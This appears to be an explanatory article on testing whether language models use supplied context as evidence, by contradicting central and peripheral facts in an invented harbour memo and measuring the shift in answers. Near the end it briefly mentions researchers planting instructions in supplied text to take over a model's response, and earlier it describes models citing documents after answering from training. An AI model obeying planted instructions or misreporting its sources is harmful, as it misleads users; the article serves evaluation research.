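# Do language models use supplied facts as evidence? Testing them by corrupting central and peripheral facts

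## What does it mean to use supplied text as evidence?

Large language models learn patterns from a vast body of text and use them to produce new text. Many products built on these models add material to a user's question before the model answers it, such as a contract, search results, or notes from earlier conversations. Supplied context is text that a person or program puts in a model's input for it to work from. Researchers want to know whether a model's answer depends on that text as evidence or would have been much the same without it. One way to find out is to change facts in the text and see whether the answer changes.

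A memo from the harbour office of Tarnwick, an invented town, says that the harbour is 6 metres deep at low tide and that the café in the ferry terminal opened in 1998. Someone gives the memo to a language model and asks whether a ferry that needs 4 metres of water can dock at low tide. The correct answer is yes. The depth is a central fact, meaning that the correct answer depends on it. The café's opening year is a peripheral fact, because the correct answer would be the same if the year were wrong.

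If the model answers yes, it may have used the depth given in the memo. But it may also have relied on the mention of a ferry terminal, since a town with one presumably has water deep enough for ferries. Or it could have guessed from the question, because people mostly ask about docking in places where ships dock. The answer alone doesn't show which of these the model used.

### Supplied context and what the model learned in training

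Parametric knowledge is what a model learned in training and can state without any supplied text. The name refers to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) combined this knowledge with a store of documents outside the model and named the combination retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A RAG system searches the store for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. One advantage is that people can inspect the store, add to it, or replace it when the world changes. These benefits depend on the model using the passages in its answer. If a system retrieves this year's harbour depth but answers with last year's, updating the store has not helped.

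An answer can be judged on factuality, which is agreement with the world regardless of the supplied context, and on faithfulness, which most commonly means agreement with that context. In *SCOPE*, Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) give a medical example of a sentence that is factual but unfaithful. A table describes a 45-year-old man with a persistent cough and a diagnosis of pneumonia, and lists his treatment as "antibiotics". A model turns the table into a sentence in which the man receives amoxicillin. Duong and colleagues count the sentence as factual because doctors commonly prescribe amoxicillin for pneumonia, but as unfaithful because the table does not name the drug.

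Calling the sentence "factual" is a little generous. It fits general medical practice, but this patient may have had doxycycline, and anyone who copied the sentence into his record would have recorded a guess as a prescription. An answer can also be faithful but false, as when it follows a document in *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) in which, for instance, wood is magnetic. Whether a model is faithful is therefore a separate question from whether more faithfulness is always better.

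A reader can check either kind of agreement by comparing the output with something else, but that comparison doesn't show what part the text played in producing the output.

### Evidence, background and cue

A model uses supplied text as evidence when its answer depends on the text's content. If the memo listed a shallower harbour, for example, the answer would change whenever the new depth changed the result of the arithmetic. Supplied text can also be inert background, which is in the input but doesn't affect the output. The café's opening year should be inert for the ferry question.

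A text can also play a third role, as a cue that changes the tone, topic or wording of the output without supporting its conclusion. This role is easy to overlook because the text does influence the output. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) named one form of this "semantic leakage". They gave OpenAI's model GPT-4o the words "He likes yellow. He works as a", and it continued with "school bus driver". When the man liked koalas instead, the model gave his favourite food as eucalyptus leaves. American school buses are yellow and koalas eat eucalyptus, but liking yellow is no reason to think that somebody drives a bus. Gonen and colleagues call the influence "undue" when the prompt and output are more closely related in meaning than one would expect in natural text.

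A cue can affect a whole document as well as the next few words. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (Holtzman and West, 2026) illustrates this with a financial assistant instructed not to mention that its company is low on capital. When a user asks for a report on an unrelated topic, the report includes phrases such as "running out of money". The instruction is not evidence for anything in the report, but a reader may guess the secret from those phrases. In the Tarnwick example, the model might add a cheerful line about coffee after the crossing, which would be less harmful but would not make its verdict on the ferry any better supported.

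These roles depend on the question. If the question is how long the café has been open, 1998 becomes relevant and the depth of the harbour becomes irrelevant.

Philosophers draw a similar distinction for human beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* separates having a good reason for a belief from holding the belief for that reason. A person can have an excellent reason for a belief but hold it because of something else. A belief can also have a cause that is not a reason for it. In Alvin Plantinga's example, someone suddenly sees Sylvia, gets rattled, drops a cup of tea, scalds a leg and comes to believe that the leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia helps cause that belief but is not evidence for it. We can apply the distinction to language models without assuming that they have beliefs. It requires only that their outputs have causes, only some of which support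 what the output asserts.

### Why a correct answer does not settle the matter

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of a system that is asked for the capital of Germany and has two documents. One states that the capital of Germany is Berlin, and the other praises Berlin's night-life. The model answers "Berlin" and cites the first document. It may have drawn the answer from that document, or it may have answered from parametric knowledge and then attached a document that happened to agree, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. The sentence and the citation are identical in both cases, so a reader can't use them to tell which one occurred. If the model had cited the night-life document, a reader could at least have caught a bad citation, because that document contains the word "Berlin" but doesn't support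 the claim.

Both explanations can also be true, since an answer may depend on the document and on training. Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has two causes and either would have been enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the middle, where either the four or the one would keep it standing. When an answer is overdetermined in this way, examining it more closely won't show how much each source contributed.

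Scores that measure how closely an answer resembles a passage have the same problem. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *The Laws of Context Allocation* that such scores don't distinguish between a passage being used and merely being on the right topic. A passage about Berlin resembles an answer about Berlin even if it contributed nothing to that answer.

A model's answers can agree with its documents a thousand times in a row without depending on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* discusses the example of a barometer, whose readings go together with storms because air pressure drives both, not because the barometer causes storms. Documents and training text also have a common source, which is the world they describe. Berlin is the capital of Germany, so accurate documents and a well-trained model will agree on this even if the documents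 have little effect on the model's answer.

### The causal definition

We can test whether a barometer's needle causes storms by moving it by hand. If storms become no more likely, the needle doesn't cause them. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes P(Y | do(X = x)) for the distribution of Y when someone sets X to the value x. This generally differs from the distribution of Y when someone only observes that X is x. Setting X by hand removes the influence of whatever normally controls it, so any remaining association must come from X's effect on Y. The change has to be "surgical", meaning that it affects Y only through X.

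For a language model, X is a fact in the supplied context and Y is the output. The output depends on a fact if changing that fact, with all else fixed, changes the distribution of outputs:

P(output | do(fact = a), rest of the input) ≠ P(output | do(fact = b), rest of the input)

for at least one pair of values a and b. In Tarnwick, someone edits the memo so that the harbour is 3 metres deep and leaves the café, the question and the model alone. If the answers go from yes to no, they depended on the depth.

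Comparing distributions of outputs is more informative than comparing single outputs, because models usually choose their words partly at random. The same memo can produce "Yes, it can dock" on one run and "Yes, with 2 metres to spare" on the next, so a difference between two single outputs proves little. Suppose the model answers yes in 98 runs out of 100 when the memo gives the harbour's depth as 6 metres, and in 5 out of 100 when it gives 3 metres. That change in the distribution would be hard to put down to chance.

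The choice of replacement value also matters. If the harbour's depth is changed from 6 metres to 5, the right answer is still yes. A model that used the depth perfectly would give the same verdict, though it might now mention 1 metre to spare. So one edit that leaves the verdict unchanged does not show that the verdict is independent of the fact.

The effect of editing a fact also depends on the rest of the input and on what the model learned in training. If the memo states the depth twice, editing one of the two sentences may not change the answer, because the other still supports it. Parametric knowledge can support an answer in the same way. If we edit the Berlin document to say that the capital is Bonn, the model may still answer "Berlin".

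Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful when the cited document is among those retrieved, supports the statement, and has a causal impact on it. If someone alters the relevant information in a faithfully cited document, either the statement should change or the process behind it should, with the model falling back on another document or on its training. Only a changed statement is visible in the output. Answers that shift reliably after a clean edit therefore depended on the fact. Answers that stay the same did not depend on it in that setting, but the fact may still have contributed to the original answer, with something else taking its place after the edit.

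Using a fact as evidence also requires more than depending on it. By the definition above, "school bus driver" depends on "yellow" as surely as a good answer about the ferry depends on the depth. When a model uses a fact as evidence, its output changes if a new fact supports a different conclusion and stays the same otherwise. This is why it is useful to edit both central and peripheral facts and compare how much the meaning of the output changes. Changing the depth to 3 metres should turn the answer about the ferry from yes to no, but changing the café's opening year to 2004 should not affect it. A model whose answer changed as readily for the café as for the harbour would be sensitive to its context but unreliable.

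### What hangs on it for a user

Google's document assistant has more than 30 million users, according to Woodward (2026) in *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook*. Google's help page *Use chat in NotebookLM* promises that chat responses "only use data from your sources" and recommends using the citations to check accuracy. This is a promise about what causes the responses. Checking the citations is useful because it can show whether the source supports the answer, but it does not establish that a different source would have produced a different answer.

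Ignoring a supplied document does little harm when the document is ordinary. Suppose a tenant uploads a lease and asks how much notice the landlord must give. A model that ignores the lease and gives the usual notice period is right only if the lease specifies that period. A tenant with an unusual lease needs the assistant most but would get a wrong answer, and the model's many correct answers about ordinary leases would have given no warning of this.

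Memory adds a further difficulty because the user may never see the supplied text. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the common design, in which the system keeps statements about the user, such as that she is vegetarian, and inserts them as text into the input of later conversations. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources. OpenAI also describes a background process it calls "dreaming", which uses many conversations to write the memory for later ones.

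A user who corrects a memory expects later answers to change, but the correction does nothing if those answers never depended on the memory. The opposite fault is what Pulipaka and colleagues call cross-domain leakage, in which a memory from one area of life influences an answer in another where it is irrelevant. For example, a user's vegetarianism should affect a recipe but not advice about a mortgage. ChatGPT can list sources under a personalised response, but OpenAI warns that the list "may not show every factor that shaped a response". To find out whether an old remark influenced an answer, the user would have to delete every copy of the remark, which can be in both a saved memory and the chat where she first mentioned it, and ask again, preferably several times.

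## How does the test with central and peripheral facts work?

The test contradicts supplied facts one at a time and measures how far the meaning of the answer moves after each edit. For the memo about the harbour at Tarnwick, a tester would go through these steps:

1. Fix the task and the context. The question is whether a ferry that needs 4 metres of water can dock at low tide, and the model, its settings and the rest of the input stay the same throughout.
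2. Label the facts. The depth of 6 metres is central, and the café's opening in 1998 is peripheral.
3. Contradict one fact at a time. In one copy of the memo the harbour is 2 metres deep and the café still opened in 1998. In another copy the harbour is still 6 metres deep and the café opened in 2004.
4. Ask the question several times, say ten, with the original memo and with each edited copy.
5. Measure the distance in meaning between outputs, pair by pair.
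6. Subtract baseline variation, which is the difference between repeated outputs when nobody has changed the context.
7. Compare the average result for central facts with the average for peripheral facts.

The tester has to label each fact as central or peripheral before seeing the model's outputs. Otherwise, they could label a fact central because corrupting it changed the answer, which would make the test circular. Labelling is easy for a two-fact memo, but people may disagree about which facts are central in a longer document. Each copy should contain only one corrupted fact because, with two, either could have changed the answer.

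One advantage of contradicting a fact rather than deleting it is that the question still has a definite answer. If the memo gives a depth of 2 metres, the correct answer is the opposite of the old one. If the memo gives no depth, the best response is abstention, meaning that the model declines to answer, and a model that answers yes anyway may be guessing. The tester needs to confirm that each edit happened. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) used automatic rules to swap names and numbers or insert a negation. A passage with nothing to swap stayed as it was, so the software recorded whether each edit had gone through.

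### The calculation

A computer can compare the meanings of outputs by turning each one into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, compare embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. One minus the similarity gives a distance, which measures difference in meaning imperfectly but well enough to show the arithmetic.

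The net shift for fact i is:

S_i = (mean distance between original and corrupted outputs) − (mean distance between pairs of original outputs)

The first term is the semantic shift, and the second is baseline variation. With ten outputs per memo, the first average covers 100 pairs and the second covers 45. The result of the whole test is:

(mean S over central facts) − (mean S over peripheral facts)

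Here is the calculation for Tarnwick, with invented numbers:

| Version of the memo | Mean distance from original outputs | Net shift |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.08 | (baseline) |
| Depth changed to 2 metres | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Café's opening changed to 2004 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

There is one fact of each kind, so the result is 0.33 − 0.03 = 0.30.

The baseline cancels out of that last subtraction, since 0.41 − 0.11 is also 0.30. Subtracting the baseline is still useful because the net shifts show whether each edit had an effect. A result of 0.30 could come from net shifts of 0.33 and 0.03, or from 0.60 and 0.30. In the second case, the café's opening year has a large effect on an answer about water depth, and the final figure doesn't show this.

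### Chance, and the effect of editing anything

The café's net shift of 0.03 could be due to chance. Rauba and colleagues check for this with a permutation test. They pool the outputs from the original and edited inputs, split them at random into two equal groups, and measure the gap between the groups. After many repeats, they check how often a random split produces a gap at least as large as the real one. If the edit had no effect, it doesn't matter which input an output came from, so the real gap should be typical of the random ones. A tester who edits many facts also needs a stricter threshold, because about one in twenty edits with no effect will pass a 5% threshold by chance.

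Rauba and colleagues also ran an experiment much like this test. They asked models for recommendations about cardiovascular disease and varied the patients' details. Some edits should not have mattered, such as a new name, while others should have, such as a cholesterol value that moved the patient into a different risk level. They counted how often the permutation test detected a change after each kind of edit. Phi-3 was the best model if they accepted a 1% rate of reactions to irrelevant edits, and Mistral-7B was the best if they accepted 5%.

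The test must also rule out the possibility, besides luck, that a model reacts to any change in wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, gave 919 medical exam questions, each describing a patient, to the model DeepSeek-R1. The model changed its answer 14.9% of the time when they swapped the patient's gender, and 14.1% of the time when they left the gender alone and reworded one sentence. The difference was not statistically significant, so the result doesn't show that the model was sensitive to gender in particular.

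Baseline variation is measured by repeating exactly the same input, so it would not have exposed the problem. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues tested 24 combinations of edit, medical question and model. The edit had a larger effect than the model's own randomness in 14 of them, but only 2 of those effects were still significant when compared with paraphrases.

Like a paraphrase, the peripheral edits in the Tarnwick test help control for a model's general reaction to edits. They change the wording, as the central edits do, so this reaction contributes to both averages and tends to cancel out when the tester subtracts one from the other. This works best if the central and peripheral edits are about the same size. When Yang and colleagues' paraphrases changed 60% of the text instead of 5%, the share of changed answers to one medical question rose from 6% to 14%. A tester who rewrites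 a paragraph to change the harbour's depth but replaces only one number to change the café's opening year will therefore get a difference even from a model that treats both facts alike.

It is also useful to test a memo that has been reworded but keeps all its facts. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) applies this idea to an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares other models' outputs. The judge compared research proposals with copies that contained a subtle defect, and with "sham" copies that had new wording in a similar style but no defect. The score is the rate at which the judge preferred the clean proposal to the defective copy, minus the rate at which it preferred the clean proposal to the sham. The judge called a tie in all 120 comparisons with shams, so the subtracted rate was zero.

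Yang and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrasing a patient's history can change its meaning slightly, which makes the comparison too strict and can hide a real effect.

### What the four possible patterns mean

In the Tarnwick numbers, the output changes only when the central facts are corrupted. This pattern would be expected if the model uses its context as evidence, but matching words could also produce it. Asked about docking, a model might find the number next to "deep" and repeat it without comparing it with the 4 metres that the ferry needs. Its output would then change with the depth but not with the café, and its verdict could still be wrong. The pattern could also occur because the central edits are larger or odder than the peripheral ones.

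If corrupting central facts and corrupting peripheral facts both change the output, the model may be brittle, reacting to any change in its input. Or the tester may have set a broader task than the one used to label the facts. Suppose the tester asks for a short notice to ferry passengers instead of a verdict on whether the ferry can dock. A sensible notice might mention that the café has been open since 1998, and it should then change when the date does. The date is relevant to that notice even though it is still peripheral to whether the ferry can dock.

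An output that stays the same after every edit suggests that the model ignored the text, but this pattern also has the most innocent explanations. The edit may have been too weak, such as a change in depth from 6 metres to 5, or the memo may state the depth a second time. *Analyzing Semantic Faithfulness of Language Models via Input Intervention on Question Answering* (Chaturvedi, Saha and colleagues, 2022) reports a case of such repetition in a standard set of stories and questions. One question asks who was unemployed. In the passage marked as the evidence, Sandy says that her father has lost his job, but Jane repeats the news later in the story. A model that gives the same answer after Sandy's line is removed is therefore correct.

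Editing one fact at a time works well when a question requires two different facts. *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026) includes questions that require a model to combine two passages, and removing either passage weakened the model's preference for the answer. When two statements supply the same fact, as with Sandy's father, the tester would have to edit both together.

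A model may also keep its answer because of knowledge from training. In another experiment in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, a Qwen model preferred the answer in question at nearly the same rate with the original text as with no text, while for a Llama model the two rates clearly differed. Keeping the old answer might even be right, for instance if the edited memo contradicts something well established.

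The formula can also miss a change. Suppose half of the original outputs are yes and half are no, and after the edit they are all no. Two original outputs disagree about half the time, and so do an original output and an edited one. The net shift is therefore about zero, even though the edit made every answer no. According to Rauba and colleagues, long inputs also make changes harder to detect.

A tester can help distinguish these explanations by asking an easier question about the same edit. Yang and colleagues did this by swapping a patient's gender and asking whether the patient was male. Two Llama models changed their answers 87% and 96% of the time, which confirmed that the method could detect a strong effect. For Tarnwick, the tester could ask how deep the harbour is. If the model answers 2 metres but still answers that the ferry can dock, it has read the new depth and failed to apply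 it. If it answers 6 metres, it may not be reading the edited line at all.

It would be strangest if the output changed only when the peripheral facts were corrupted. The answer might then depend on a cue, as when GPT-4o was told that a man likes yellow and said he was a school bus driver. The tester might also have mislabelled which facts are central. Another possible cause is that the model already knows some of the facts but not others. If the memo described a famous harbour, the model might know the real depth and use it whatever depth the memo gave, but rely on the memo for the year the café opened. It would then repeat the corrupted year and ignore the corrupted depth. This would reflect how the model weighs its sources rather than confusion about which fact matters.

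### The direction of the change

The distance between two outputs measures how much the answer changed, but not whether it changed to the right one. After the depth changes to 2 metres, the output should change from "Yes, it can dock" to a no. But a model could also reply that the memo is unclear, or that the ferry should come back in spring, and both replies would also differ from the original answer. The tester therefore needs to write down in advance which answer the new fact supports, and count how many outputs give it.

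An output adopts a corrupted fact when it repeats the false value that the corruption introduced. Checking for adoption isn't enough to tell whether the model used the fact as evidence. The sentence "The harbour is 2 metres deep, so the ferry can dock" adopts the false depth, but its conclusion doesn't follow from that depth. A plain "No" does follow from it, even though it doesn't mention the number. It is harmless for an output to repeat the café's false year, 2004, in an aside, as long as the verdict on the ferry stays the same.

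The direction in which a model's probabilities shift can also reveal an effect too small to change many answers. Yang and colleagues gave models biographies of professors and nurses and asked for the person's profession. For the larger of two Qwen models, changing the person's gender altered the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. But changing a biography from male to female consistently lowered the log-odds of "professor", a measure of how strongly the model favoured that answer, by about half a unit. Measuring this required the model's probabilities, which companies often don't provide, and the test covered a choice between two answers, not free text.

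The consistent direction in that experiment was a bias. A tester who checks only whether the output changes predictably would count it as a success, so the tester has to base the prediction on what the edited fact supports, not on how the model usually behaves.

### Earlier tests by deletion and negation

Researchers compared the important and unimportant parts of an input before large language models existed. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), Samek, Binder and colleagues studied heatmaps, which mark the parts of a picture that supposedly led a neural network to classify it as, say, a bicycle. They filled small squares of the picture with random colours, starting with the squares that the heatmap ranked highest ("most relevant first"), and recorded how fast the network's score for its original answer fell. They also worked in the opposite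 order ("least relevant first"), which should hardly lower the score at the beginning.

The gap between the two, averaged over all steps and pictures, was:

(score after removing the least relevant squares) − (score after removing the most relevant squares)

Both orders start from the same picture, so this equals the drop in score from removing relevant squares minus the drop from removing irrelevant ones. The Tarnwick calculation is the same subtraction, with facts in place of squares and meanings in place of scores.

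Samek and colleagues also ran into two problems that affect tests on text. Blurring the relevant squares barely lowered the score, because the network could still recognise what was in them. Similarly, changing a harbour's depth to 5 metres in a text may not affect the answer if a ferry can still dock there. On one collection of pictures, corrupting squares in the order given by one type of heatmap lowered the score less than corrupting them in a random order. Samek and colleagues attributed this to the heatmaps, which worked poorly on pictures unlike those in the network's training. They used a fixed network to judge different rankings, whereas the test with central and peripheral facts uses a fixed ranking to judge a model. Even so, the ranking is one of the first things to check when the result looks absurd.

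DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *ERASER*, brought deletion tests to a collection of seven language datasets, in which people had marked the snippets of text that supported the right answer. Their two measures start from the probability that a model gives to its original answer:

comprehensiveness = (probability with the full text) − (probability without the snippet)

sufficiency = (probability with the full text) − (probability with the snippet alone)

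High comprehensiveness means that removing the snippet made the model less confident, so the snippet had influenced the answer. If comprehensiveness is negative, the model became more confident without the text that was supposed to be its reason. Sufficiency works the other way round, despite its name, because a value near zero means that the snippet alone gave the model about as much confidence as the full text. In the Tarnwick example, testing sufficiency would mean keeping the harbour's depth and deleting everything else, including the café.

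DeYoung and colleagues borrowed a method from Samek and colleagues, removing more and more of the input in order of importance, and used random orders for comparison. On film reviews, removing the words that one popular method ranked highest lowered the model's probability for its answer by 0.187 on average, while removing random words lowered it by 0.058. The random comparison shows that nearly a third of the first drop comes from deleting any words at all, rather than from the ranking.

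Removing the less relevant text can show whether it mattered. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), models shifted their stated political views after reading long material on a topic. The views shifted less when the input contained only the sentences most closely related to the survey questions. The removed sentences, which a tester might well have labelled peripheral, seem to have contributed to the shift, though shortening the input could also have reduced it.

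Chaturvedi and colleagues used both deletion and contradiction in their 2022 study of question answering. They tested two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, which were widely used at the time, and two of OpenAI's InstructGPT models. For the deletion test on stories, they first cut each story off after the sentence that supported the answer, in case later sentences repeated it. This barely changed accuracy. RoBERTa-large gave exactly the right answer 77.7% of the time with the full story and 77.3% with the shortened one. They then removed the supporting sentence too, so the correct response was that the answer was unknown. RoBERTa-large still gave the same answer as before 55.7% of the time, and across the six smaller models the figure was about half.

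These numbers need some care, because the smaller models could answer many of the questions only by copying words from the story. Chaturvedi and colleagues therefore put the answer back as a fragment. For a question about where Alan goes after work, one story became "Alan works in an office. park." A person might guess "park" too, so in a better version they put the answer words into an unrelated sentence. From a story about a puppy called Rudy, they removed the sentence saying that he and Thomas had been friends for almost a year, and added one about somebody who had not seen their family for almost a year. XLNet-large still answered that the friendship had lasted "almost a year". In this version the six models gave the original answer between 28% and 46% of the time, so they were often picking out a phrase of the right type without reading what it described.

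In the negation test, Chaturvedi and colleagues rewrote the supporting passages to reverse the right answers to 275 yes-or-no questions about stories and 159 about encyclopedia articles. Only about a tenth of the story edits just added or removed a "no" or "not". One story question asked whether someone had broken into a house. The edit changed a door that someone had apparently kicked in to an open door, which left the possibility that the killers had been invited in. The intended answer is "no", but a careful reader might prefer "not necessarily".

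The test scores the new outputs against the reversed answer, so it checks whether an answer changed in the right direction as well as whether it changed. On the story questions, the InstructGPT model text-davinci-003 was right 94.2% of the time before the edits and 61.5% after them. A model that ignored the edits would have scored only about 6% after them, because nearly all of its old answers would now have been wrong. Text-davinci-003 was right both before and after the edit for 56.7% of the questions, so it switched correctly in about three-fifths of the cases where it had started with the right answer. BERT-base did much worse on the encyclopedia questions. It was right 68.6% of the time at first, but right both times for only 8.8% of the questions, which means that it mostly repeated its old answers.

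After the six smaller models were trained to answer "unknown" when the supporting sentence was missing, they gave the original answer in the story deletion test about 6% of the time, down from about half. Some of this drop probably came from the models recognising loose fragments. When the answer words were in a full sentence, the retrained RoBERTa models still gave the original answer only about 6% of the time, but BERT-base did so 36% of the time. The training made no significant difference to results on the negation test, so a model can learn to notice that evidence is missing without learning to follow evidence that has changed. Newer models do respond to changed evidence in at least some settings. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), Llama and Qwen models lost more accuracy when the experimenters altered the evidence most relevant to a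 claim than when they deleted it.

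## How is it decided which facts are central?

Sorting facts into central and peripheral by hand is quick for the Tarnwick memo but slow for a long contract or a year of stored conversations, so researchers use shortcuts. They score each fact by its similarity to the question, reuse existing human annotations, have a language model rate the facts, or remove each fact and measure how the output changes. These methods often label the same fact differently, and labelling facts by their measured effect can make the test meaningless.

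### Similarity to the question

The cheapest label uses embeddings, the lists of numbers that can also compare outputs. A tester turns the question and each fact into embeddings q and f and computes their cosine similarity:

cos(q, f) = (q · f) / (|q| × |f|)

The top of the fraction is found by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the products. The bottom is the product of the lists' lengths when each list is drawn as an arrow. Dividing by it means that only the arrows' directions affect the score. If the question were represented by (3, 4) and the harbour's depth by (4, 3), the similarity would be 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A fact about a café represented by (4, −3) would score 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers. The tester labels the highest-scoring facts central. The multilingual fact-checking study used the same method to choose which evidence to alter.

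A high score mostly means that two texts share a topic. *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026) distinguishes training a model to match sentences of similar meaning from training it to find passages for a question. Suppose the memo also contains the line "The harbour office answers questions about ferries docking at low tide." That line shares most of its words with the question and might well outscore the line about depth, but has no bearing on the answer.

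Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, built such cases on purpose. For a question about who published the game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, one text repeated the title and added that the game had received mixed reviews. Another named Ubisoft as the publisher, but surrounded that sentence with material about a town in Nigeria. Models that use embeddings to rank texts ranked the one without the answer higher. When Fayyaz and colleagues combined several such distractions, even the best models ranked the text with the answer higher less than 10% of the time.

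Similarity can also miss a fact that the answer needs. In *LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for a workout routine, and a good reply depends on the user's age, which came up only indirectly in a conversation about something else. A system that ranked past conversations by similarity put a relevant one in its top five for about six of the 895 hardest questions. Okite and colleagues had selected relevant conversations for low similarity and irrelevant ones for high similarity, so we can't infer from this result how often similarity misses needed facts in ordinary use.

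### Human marks and model ratings

People can judge what a sentence establishes as well as what it is about. For *HotpotQA* (2018), Yang, Qi and colleagues collected 113,000 questions about Wikipedia articles and had crowd workers mark the sentences that support each answer. *F1 is Not Enough!* (2020) describes a version of the task in which the model receives two articles containing the supporting sentences and eight distractors. A tester can take both central and peripheral facts directly from such a collection.

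The marks may be too coarse to show which facts are central. In MuSiQue, another collection of questions, they cover whole paragraphs. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Context Pruning*, found that a marked paragraph typically contains one or two sentences that matter and several that are filler. They trained a small model on these marks to pick out useful sentences, and a language model answering from its selections was exactly right 44.1% of the time at best. With a selector trained on cleaner, sentence-level marks from a different collection, the figure was 46.6%. The gap is small, but coarse marks would affect a corruption test more directly, because editing filler labelled "central" should not change the answer, and a good model would then look insensitive to central facts.

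A language model can rate thousands of facts at little cost, though its ratings tend to be too high. For *NormasTCU* (Fernandes, Castro and colleagues, 2026), four auditors at Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts graded legal documents as irrelevant, partially relevant or relevant to a search, and three language models then graded the same 812 search-document pairs. On a scale from 0 to 2, the models' grades differed from the auditors' by 0.46 to 0.66 on average and were usually higher. Agreement measured by Cohen's κ (0 at chance level, 1 if perfect) ranged from 0.32 to 0.53.

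Even so, the models' grades often ranked 15 search systems in nearly the same order as the human grades did. They were less reliable for measuring precision and recall, which depend on where the line is drawn between relevant and irrelevant documents. A tester who sorts facts into central and peripheral also needs to draw that line correctly. If a model rates every fact about the harbour as relevant, the ferry terminal's paint colour could be classed as central.

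Researchers disagree about how much to trust such ratings. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) describes one study in which the ratings correlated strongly with those of trained assessors and were generally better than those of crowd workers, and another in which researchers argued that models miss distinctions people notice. Ratings also depend on the instructions. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026), from a long-running evaluation of search systems, gives a prompt for rating passages from 0 to 4. A passage that answers one part of the question gets 2, but the model is instructed to subtract 2 if the passage contains a lot of irrelevant material. A passage with one decisive sentence could therefore get 0, the same score as a passage on a different subject.

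### Measured effect and the circularity problem

Leave-one-out removes one fact at a time and records how much the probability of the model's original answer falls. This applies comprehensiveness, the deletion measure that DeYoung and colleagues used, to a single fact. It measures how much the model relied on the fact, whether or not it should have. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes contributive attribution, which looks for the text that caused a statement, from corroborative attribution, which looks for text that supports it. If a model misreads a sentence and draws a false conclusion, the sentence contributed to the conclusion without corroborating it.

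A fact's influence on a model's response can differ greatly from its centrality to the document. In one experiment, researchers planted instructions in supplied text to take over the model's response, and their method of measuring influence ranked the planted instruction first more than 95% of the time. That is very useful for catching an attack, but a tester who labelled facts by influence would have to label the planted instruction the most central fact in the document.

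The same problem would ruin the test with central and peripheral facts, because no model could fail if "central" meant "moves this model's output". A model might base its answer about the ferry on the café's opening year, so that changing the year gives a net shift of 0.33 and changing the depth gives 0.03. If the labels are based on the question, the depth is central and the result is 0.03 − 0.33 = −0.30, which exposes the fault. If they are based on the model's behaviour, the opening year becomes central and the result is 0.33 − 0.03 = 0.30, the same as the sensible model's.

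Labelling facts on one set of runs and testing them on another would reduce the effect of chance, but the café would still be labelled central. Using a second model to label the facts helps more, although two models trained on similar text may be misled by the same cues. It is safest for the tester to label facts by what the question requires, without looking at the model under test.

### Two notes that give the same depth

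Leave-one-out also fails when the text repeats a fact. Suppose the Tarnwick memo contains two notes, A from the harbour master and B from a surveyor, that both give the harbour's depth as 6 metres. Let v be 1 if a set of notes is enough to establish that the ferry can dock, and 0 otherwise. Either note is enough, so v(A) = v(B) = v(A, B) = 1, while v(no notes) = 0.

The leave-one-out score for A is v(A, B) − v(B) = 1 − 1 = 0, and B also gets 0. By these scores, neither note matters, although nobody could answer the question if both were removed.

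Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players, avoid this by considering every subset of the notes. For n notes, note i receives:

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of notes in it. With two notes, both weights are ½:

φ_A = ½ [v(A) − v(no notes)] + ½ [v(A, B) − v(B)] = ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = ½

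Note B also gets ½. If we add the notes in random order, whichever comes first settles the question and gets the credit, and each comes first half the time.

Now suppose that the notes complement each other instead. A gives the harbour's depth, B gives the depth the ferry needs, and the question mentions neither. The scores for each note are then:

| | Leave one out | Add one alone | Shapley value |
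|---|---|---|---|
| Either note is enough | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Both notes are needed | 1 | 0 | ½ |

A note with a Shapley value of ½ can be either a spare copy or indispensable. The values also shrink as the number of copies grows. If ten notes gave the depth, each would get 0.1, and a tester whose threshold for "central" was 0.2 would count none of them as central. It is simpler to treat all statements of the same fact as one item and edit them together, which also keeps the memo from contradicting itself.

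In this example, v depends only on what the notes establish, so the labels don't depend on any model. If v were a model's probability of answering yes, the Shapley values would measure how much each fact influences that model's answer, and the reasoning would be circular again.

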